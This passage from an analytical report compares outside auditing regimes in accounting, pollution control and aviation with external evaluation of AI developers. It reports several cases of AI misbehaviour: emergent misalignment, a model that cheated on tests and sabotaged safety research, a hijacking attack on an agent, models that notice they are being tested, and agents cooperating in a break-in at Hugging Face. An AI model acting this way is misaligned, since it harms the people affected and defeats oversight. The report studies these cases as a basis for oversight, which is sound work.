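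These rivals needed different amounts of trust because they had different amounts to lose if they were deceived. A power company that believed a false report about another plant could share the cost of an accident there, so it wanted accurate inspections even of companies it liked. Chemical regulators mostly wanted to avoid needless work and had no military secrets to protect. The superpowers feared that a mistake would give the other side better weapons, so each insisted on bringing its own equipment. The physicists in Glasgow came to trust their Russian colleagues by working beside them, but the two governments did not have to trust anyone's character once their instruments gave matching results.

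Each arrangement also has a weakness. INPO found the trouble at Peach Bottom but couldn't make the company fix it. Mutual Acceptance of Data can oblige governments to accept a study designed to answer the wrong question. Seismic monitoring produced good evidence for years before the American government was willing to assess it fairly.

The superpowers could monitor each other's underground nuclear tests because seismic waves cross borders. Seismologists in Norway, for example, could check Soviet claims without Soviet permission. An AI model tested inside its developer's own data centre gives off no such signal, and companies and governments can't create one by agreement. This is a serious difficulty for any US and Chinese talks on AI that aim for more than an exchange of promises.

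## When has outside evidence been accepted too easily?

Organisations can rely on a favourable finding that deserves little weight. This is the opposite of the mistake American officials made when they spent years doubting Soviet figures for nuclear test yields that were probably honest. Investors trusted accounting firms that had passed each other's inspections. An Indian pollution regulator accepted reports from auditors whom the polluters had hired. Aviation authorities let the Boeing 737 MAX fly largely because American officials had approved it.

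### Accounting firms that reviewed each other

A company that sells shares to the American public must hire an outside accounting firm to audit its accounts. Until 2002 the accounting firms checked one another's work. About 1,200 firms, which audited some 17,000 public companies, took part, and each had to have another firm review it every three years. A five-member board, funded by the firms, oversaw the reviews. Most of what follows comes from the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

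In the autumn of 2001 Deloitte & Touche was finishing its review of Arthur Andersen, another of the five largest accounting firms. Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its results, the energy company Enron announced that it would correct four years of published accounts. Andersen was Enron's auditor, and the year before, it had earned $1 million a week in audit and consultancy fees from Enron, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001).

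Deloitte then did extra work, sampling other audits by Andersen's Houston office, which had handled Enron, and examining Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transaction involved in Enron's corrections. It did not review the Enron audits themselves, because the scheme's standards normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit.

Arthur Andersen passed a review by Deloitte, which looked at 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that the firm's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte had reported no problems in its previous review, in 1998. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that this time Deloitte criticised how Andersen documented some procedures and communicated with clients' audit committees, but these criticisms did not change the verdict.

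Deloitte may have been right about the 240 audits. Its job was to judge whether Andersen's quality control system was sound, and under the scheme a clean report gave no assurance about any single audit. But investors wanted to know whether they could rely on accounts that Andersen had approved, and Deloitte was not allowed to review the audit they had most reason to worry about.

### Why a competitor might be lenient

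Deloitte had competing interests when it praised Andersen. It could have won clients from a disgraced Andersen, which made its praise look more credible, but it also knew that another large firm would soon be reviewing Deloitte.

Suppose that a damning report would cost any large firm $100 million in fees, and that its lost clients would spread evenly among the other four. Deloitte would gain $25 million by condemning Andersen. If doing so raised the chance of a damning report on Deloitte by more than 25 percentage points, Deloitte would expect to lose money. The firms would not need to agree on anything for this incentive to exist. KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young that year, so a firm that received a harsh review might not be the one to retaliate. But each of the five had reason to keep harsh reviews from becoming normal.

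A clean report is weak evidence when the reviewer fears retaliation, or when the reviewer is a competitor that has agreed to exchange praise, because firms with poor controls would usually get a clean report too.

The most direct evidence of leniency is second-hand. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002) relays a Wall Street Journal article about a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. The SEC's staff examined reviews of the five largest firms and found that final assessments often ignored what the staff considered major mistakes. The SEC dropped the study after its chairman changed in August 2001, so the details are hard to check.

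The published results suggest but do not establish that large audit firms were lenient when reviewing each other. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. The firm still received a clean report in its next review, whereas Ernst & Young gave a qualified report to McGladrey & Pullen, a firm outside the top five. Large firms could also have received better reports because they had better controls.

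Reciprocity cannot fully explain Andersen's clean report, because the oversight board's staff spent about 700 hours watching Deloitte's review and agreed with the result. The board was not fully independent, since the firms funded it and its chairman had been an Andersen partner until 1981. But the rule that kept the Enron audits closed also applied to its staff, so even a reviewer more willing to criticise Andersen might have passed the firm.

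### What Congress changed

By the time Andersen announced its result, the Public Oversight Board was close to giving up. The SEC had wanted special reviews of whether firms were obeying the independence rules, but in May 2000 the accountants' organisation had refused to pay for them. An expert panel had recommended telling reviewers that their main client was the board, not the firm under review, but the profession's committee rejected the idea. In January 2002 the board voted to disband. It told the Senate that people had come to see the reviews as "clubby" and ineffective, and recommended ending them for firms that audited more than 100 public companies.

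Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July, weeks after another Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, admitted overstating its profits by billions of dollars. The Act set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which is legally a private non-profit but is supervised by the SEC. The Board's own staff inspect the largest accounting firms every year, and public companies pay for most of its work, so the firms cannot cut off its funding. The Act also expressly allows inspectors to examine audits that are the subject of a lawsuit.

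These changes dealt with the reviewers' fear of retaliation and with the closed files. But companies went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any firm that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

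Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator over two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In the control group, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
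- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the audit found.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to some control plants, which showed how bad the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 93% of control plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

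Some of that gap could have arisen innocently, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, whereas the engineers arrived unannounced. But advance notice would not explain why so many readings clustered just below the limit. Plants in the other group also knew when their auditors were coming, yet their gap was much smaller.

Across all the pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant in the reformed group. Their training was the same in both groups, so their honesty depended heavily on who had hired them and who might check their work.

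Six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at control plants. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the way the regulator punished offenders. The regulator warned of closure or had utilities cut off in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants just over the limit, but in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, so honest reports mattered most to the worst polluters. Part of the estimate also comes from a few extremely dirty control plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the highest readings.

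The experiment cannot show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of it. Reported pollution at those plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues think higher pay alone would have done little, since an unchecked auditor could have taken the extra money without reporting more accurately. They also warn that auditors and the engineers who check them might start to collude over a longer period.

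Officials, auditors and plant owners all told the researchers that the old audits were unreliable, and officials only skimmed them. The regulator accepted the reports as paperwork without believing them. This was still harmful, because a plant met its legal duty by filing a report, and the regulator had no usable evidence against it.

### How the 737 MAX won approval abroad

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

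Every country's aviation authority must approve an aircraft type before local airlines can fly it, but the authority in the maker's home country does most of the checking. For Boeing, that is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since May 2011, had steadily increased the home authority's share of this work. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Patrick Ky, who ran the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), told members of the European Parliament that his agency had become less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved.

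The FAA had itself delegated part of the work to Boeing, and this worried members of the same parliament's transport committee, according to Insurance Journal (2019). European approval of the aircraft therefore depended partly on Boeing's judgement as well as the FAA's. After the crashes, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA, EASA and eight other countries' authorities examined the original approval. It concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

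Chemical regulators under the OECD's system accept another country's measurements but reach their own verdicts, whereas the aviation authorities had largely accepted the other country's verdict too. Suppose one authority has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. If a second, equally good authority searches separately, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If the second relies on the first, the chance stays at 10%, and thirty more approvals on the same basis would not lower it. The real gain from a second search would be smaller, because both authorities would start from Boeing's documents and might be misled in the same way.

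### Leaving the FAA behind

On 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA told other authorities that the Boeing 737 MAX was still airworthy. China grounded it the same day. EASA, Britain, Australia and Singapore followed on 12 March, while the FAA repeated that it had no basis to ground the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data that linked the accident to the Lion Air crash of October 2018.

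The other authorities had reason to be alarmed even though nobody had yet explained the second crash. Suppose a modern airliner crashes fatally once in five million flights, and the new model had made half a million. The chance of two or more fatal crashes by then would be about 1 in 200. Aviation authorities watch many types of aircraft, so one of them will occasionally crash this often by chance. But a needless grounding for a few weeks would have cost money, whereas a third crash could have killed another planeload of people.

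EASA then refused to leave it to the FAA to decide on the aircraft's return to service. According to City AM's *Boeing 737 Max*, EASA also demanded a design review that went beyond the immediate problem, and wanted the two accidents to be sufficiently understood. AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* explains that Boeing's design changes needed EASA's own approval. EASA said that pilot training could not make up for an unacceptable design. Its staff carried out their own flight tests and simulator sessions.

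EASA cleared the 737 MAX on 27 January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. It required much the same repairs, but it also let pilots silence a false stall warning that might distract them and temporarily barred the autopilot from certain precision landings. Boeing promised further changes at EASA's insistence. Other authorities had also suggested that more fixes were needed, but only EASA had set out what it expected and when, according to Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return*.

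Ky described the assessment as fully independent of Boeing and the FAA. EASA made its own judgement, but it worked with both and needed Boeing's information. EASA also had its own interests. It had approved the original aircraft and needed to restore its reputation, and Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, is European. A sceptic in Washington could have suspected EASA of being too strict. But it reached broadly the same conclusion as the FAA, which makes that suspicion less plausible and gives airlines better grounds for confidence than the FAA's approval alone.

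### Matching the safeguard to the cause

| Why people trusted too easily | Safeguard | Time | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers expected to be reviewed in turn | Permanent inspectors who belong to no firm | Yearly inspections of the largest firms | Fees from public companies | Any audit file, including disputed ones |
| The plant chose and paid its auditor | Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements | A second visit, usually within weeks | About $1,300 per plant, including some spending on cleaner equipment | Unannounced entry to the plant |
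| One authority relied on another's approval | Its own tests and design review | Over 20 months, ending about ten weeks after the FAA | Specialist staff, test flights and idle aircraft | The maker's designs, simulators and aircraft |

Duflo and colleagues roughly estimated the $1,300 and compared it with about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. EASA's 20 months overstate the delay caused by independence, because Boeing had to redesign the software anyway. The extra ten weeks are closer to the true delay, but they don't include the cost of staff.

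A safeguard that addresses one cause may do nothing about another. Paying Deloitte from a central fund would not have stopped it worrying about its own next review. Using government inspectors doesn't always solve the problem either. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because the regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing. An evaluator that refuses an AI developer's money may still depend on that developer for access to its models.

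Rechecking a random sample would probably have helped in all three cases, and it takes much less work than repeating every check. If engineers recheck a random 20% of readings, an auditor who invents ten has only an 11% chance of avoiding a recheck on all of them. The sample needs to be random, or at least chosen by the checker. An aviation authority that examined only the systems a maker described as new and important could have missed MCAS, which Boeing had presented as a minor addition to existing controls.

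Checkers also need a way to insist on access. The Public Oversight Board asked the large accounting firms for documents in July 2001, still did not have them in January 2002, and had no power to compel the firms to hand them over. EASA, by contrast, could keep the 737 MAX grounded in Europe until Boeing answered its questions.

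## How have AI developers responded to safety evidence from outside groups?

EASA could keep the 737 MAX on the ground in Europe until Boeing answered its questions. Most outside groups that test AI systems have no such power and can only publish, persuade or ask for access. Developers have fixed errors they could measure themselves, sometimes within months, but have been much less willing to let outsiders see how they decide that a model is safe enough.

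### Face analysis before and after an audit

Few people have measured what an outside audit of AI changes. The best early attempt concerned software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three companies' products on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. They reported in *Gender Shades* (2018) that the software made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. They told the companies before publishing, as security researchers do in coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

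All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
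| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

General progress in the field should have helped all five companies, yet Amazon and Kairos performed in 2018 much as the other three had a year earlier. Publicly naming those three therefore probably made a difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and the auditors did not choose the first three at random. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs to expect, so they may have improved more on this test than in ordinary use.

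IBM's response shows why someone should repeat the test after a fix. The company announced that its new version misclassified about 3.5% of darker-skinned women, using photographs it had collected itself. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17%. Some of the gap may come from the different photographs, and from IBM counting only the guesses its software was confident about.

Amazon disputed the audit. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud-computing business, said that the researchers had used an outdated version of the software and that Amazon's own test of a newer one, on over 12,000 images, found no significant difference between ethnic groups. He also objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is what police forces use such software for. Amazon, he added, advised the police to accept only matches with 99% confidence. Wood was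 right that the tasks differ, so the audit is limited evidence about wrongful arrests. But that difference doesn't refute what Raji and Buolamwini found about the product they tested, which Amazon was selling at the time.

### Which recommendations OpenAI took up

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Because OpenAI could not recall the model once it was released, it first tried to retrain it for harm, to see whether a malicious user could make it dangerously good at biology or hacking. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. METR's account, published that October, is unusual because it records what happened to the recommendations.

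| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, one more than METR did. METR does not explain the difference, but it describes the sixth urgent item as partly addressed, and counting that item would bring its total to nine.

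OpenAI mostly accepted requests to improve its existing experiments. METR was concerned about ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA score might decide whether OpenAI classed a model as high-risk. OpenAI corrected faults in the test and reran it on every model. It also added laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes to the retraining data. METR had also asked which of the model's failures were refusals and which showed a lack of ability. OpenAI responded with graphs for a version of the model retrained only to stop refusing, and described how it had done the retraining.

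OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent item, METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model high-risk. OpenAI replied that it judged holistically, from test results, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can check a model's score but cannot tell whether any score would have led OpenAI to call the model high-risk.

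The count of eight in 17 is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats criticism in general. OpenAI limited METR's review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and did not ask whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account. According to METR, OpenAI's review of the account changed none of the conclusions. The only material cut was a comparison of the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI removed because it regards drafts as confidential. The comparison was part of METR's discussion of the missing criteria, the subject of the only urgent recommendation still in dispute.

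### Findings that developers could reproduce

Developers took up a finding about "emergent misalignment" more fully, although nobody had hired the researchers who discovered it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and did not mention the flaws. The retrained model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It answered a set of open-ended questions with statements such as praise for enslaving humans about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the bad code was not enough by itself to cause it.

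OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect within four months. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanied the effect, which they reversed with a small amount of training on good examples. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a related problem in its own training tasks. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the wider misbehaviour, and Anthropic said it had begun using this technique on its Claude models.

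The finding had several advantages over METR's request for thresholds. Betley and colleagues had used a retraining service that OpenAI sold to the public, and they published their data, so a developer could repeat the experiment without their help. The result was also scientifically surprising, and developers could accept it without having to delay a release. One comparison is not enough to determine which of these advantages mattered most.

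Government testers have had similar success with working attacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, and took control in about half their attempts. OpenAI chose to publicise the case, which it presents as an example of rapid repair, but the attack, like Project Zero's reports, was hard to dispute.

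### From testing a model to examining a company

Testing a finished model cannot show what happened during its training or how its developer uses it internally, and it is less informative when the model recognises the test. *Scheming research* records what Apollo Research, which specialises in AI deception, has found for several developers. Apollo declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model remarked so often on being tested that good behaviour would have been weak evidence.

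Evaluators have partly filled gaps in their evidence by asking the developer. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it relied on its own tests, the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's assertions about how it had trained the model. An outside assessment that depends on a developer's assertions is only partly independent.

In its progress report that November, METR (2025) proposed to assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of AI, and to combine the results into a public report. METR (2026) published the first, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026. Each participating company provided its most capable internal model, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and private information about how the company used and monitored its AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies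 then decided what confidential information METR could disclose.

This format had two advantages over a review before a product launch. METR could examine models that the companies were using but had not released, and it had no launch date to meet. But a company could still keep an embarrassing fact out of the public report by calling it confidential, and readers could not easily have known that it had done so.

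### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Three researchers went to OpenAI, expecting to stay two days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the work took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Their report of 26 August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

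The researchers could not read all the records, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, saying these agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". This is a good reason to treat the exact counts with caution. The main conclusion, that many agents cooperated, is more reliable because a person can check it by reading a modest number of the messages.

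OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. Accounting firms that reviewed each other had a similar reason to be lenient. METR and Redwood gained nothing by admitting this fear, so the admission is credible. It suggests that the public version was milder than it might have been.

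During the same summer, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine how the company monitors its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers were escorted, used OpenAI devices that never left the building, and could see internal code and documents. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary, published on 22 October. The evaluators had agreed not to independently disclose anything OpenAI had redacted.

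### Bargaining over who may publish

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. More than 200 researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

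Reuters' sources said OpenAI and Anthropic still wanted strict editorial control in private negotiations on 5 October, although Anthropic seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before already controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not want the right to approve whole reports.

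The companies feared that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since METR works with several competing companies. But an evaluator who can work for only one developer depends on it more and cannot compare its practices with those of others. An employee who watches an interview may also discourage a colleague from speaking freely.

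### The October dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR over the Hugging Face incident. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it,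 according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI generally keeps such matters private. The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the dispute believed the researchers.

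Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The two accounts may both be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule and still lose their job mainly for being troublesome. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR, but the company instead signed a new agreement with METR in November.

The dismissals could still make evaluators' work harder, whoever is right. An employee who doesn't know what the three shared, or which rule it broke, has reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. At Peach Bottom, people working in the plant, not visiting inspectors, revealed that operators were sleeping.

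### What Anthropic has arranged

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the access as roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can challenge them in public without revealing the redacted material. METR does not need approval to publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports.

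Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish subject to redactions. Those at the highest level work much as employees do, and only METR has this access so far. SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A new evaluator may have to behave in a way that Anthropic likes before it can publish unwelcome findings without approval.

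METR published a substantial report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it came from a separate project that began before the September pledge. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's internal index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thought AI had caused most of the acceleration.

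Anthropic cut a good deal from the public version of METR's work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as writing that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

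McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weak evidence of how Anthropic responds to bad news. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may well be pleased to hear that its technology is improving twice as fast as before. A better test would be how Anthropic responds to a finding that it broke one of its own safety rules. No report from the October arrangement seems to have appeared by late November, so METR's new publication rights have not yet been tested.

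### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California had just sued the company over the loss of control of its agents. It also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact from late September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

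| Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and possibly its monitoring | Versions of the model saved during that run, with training and monitoring records |
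| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's work is limited to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which also selects the employees Apollo may speak to and handles any follow-up about confidential information. OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

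Apollo's agreement also has a rule on attestation, or formal confirmation by the company. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If no log survives, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation to publish what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or grudge, but it also lets the company block publication of facts that only its employees know, which are the facts that interviews are best at uncovering.

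Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted report.

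Both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do independently after the summer pilot. Readers can then allow for the missing evidence, but they cannot assume the worst, as a regulator might when a company leaves out a test result, because OpenAI could have an innocent reason to withhold it. Apollo's agreement forbids redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI decides what counts as confidential.

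### Is this "employee-level" access?

OpenAI argues that each evaluator's access should be limited to what its question requires. An employee accepts the company's rules and can be fired for breaking them, whereas an evaluator may visit a competitor next month. OpenAI says the four evaluators will see some of the same material as its own researchers, including source code and training data, and calls this a first phase.

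Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI approve the investigators, choose which employees they meet or set different terms for each group. It also quotes METR, which said in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones is an interested source, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But Transluce, which hopes to do a larger assessment for OpenAI in 2027, itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The critics are clearly right that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the agreements and thinks the evaluators are well chosen.

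How much the limits matter depends on what an evaluator is trying to establish. One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Finding one clear attempt would refute it, even if Apollo could see only a few records. Confirming it is much harder. If a model misbehaved in one week of the year and Apollo examined ten weeks chosen at random, Apollo would have about an 80% chance of missing that week. If OpenAI chose the weeks, a clean result would depend partly on which ones it picked.

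### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR uses the free model access it gets from developers for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

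Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to AI developers. Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company can do useful safety work for a customer, but its praise of that customer deserves less weight than METR's would.

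The developer also picks the evaluator and can decide not to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more honest under a package of changes that included random assignment and surprise checks of their work. Under all the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company still chooses the evaluator.

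### Reporting a flaw without an invitation

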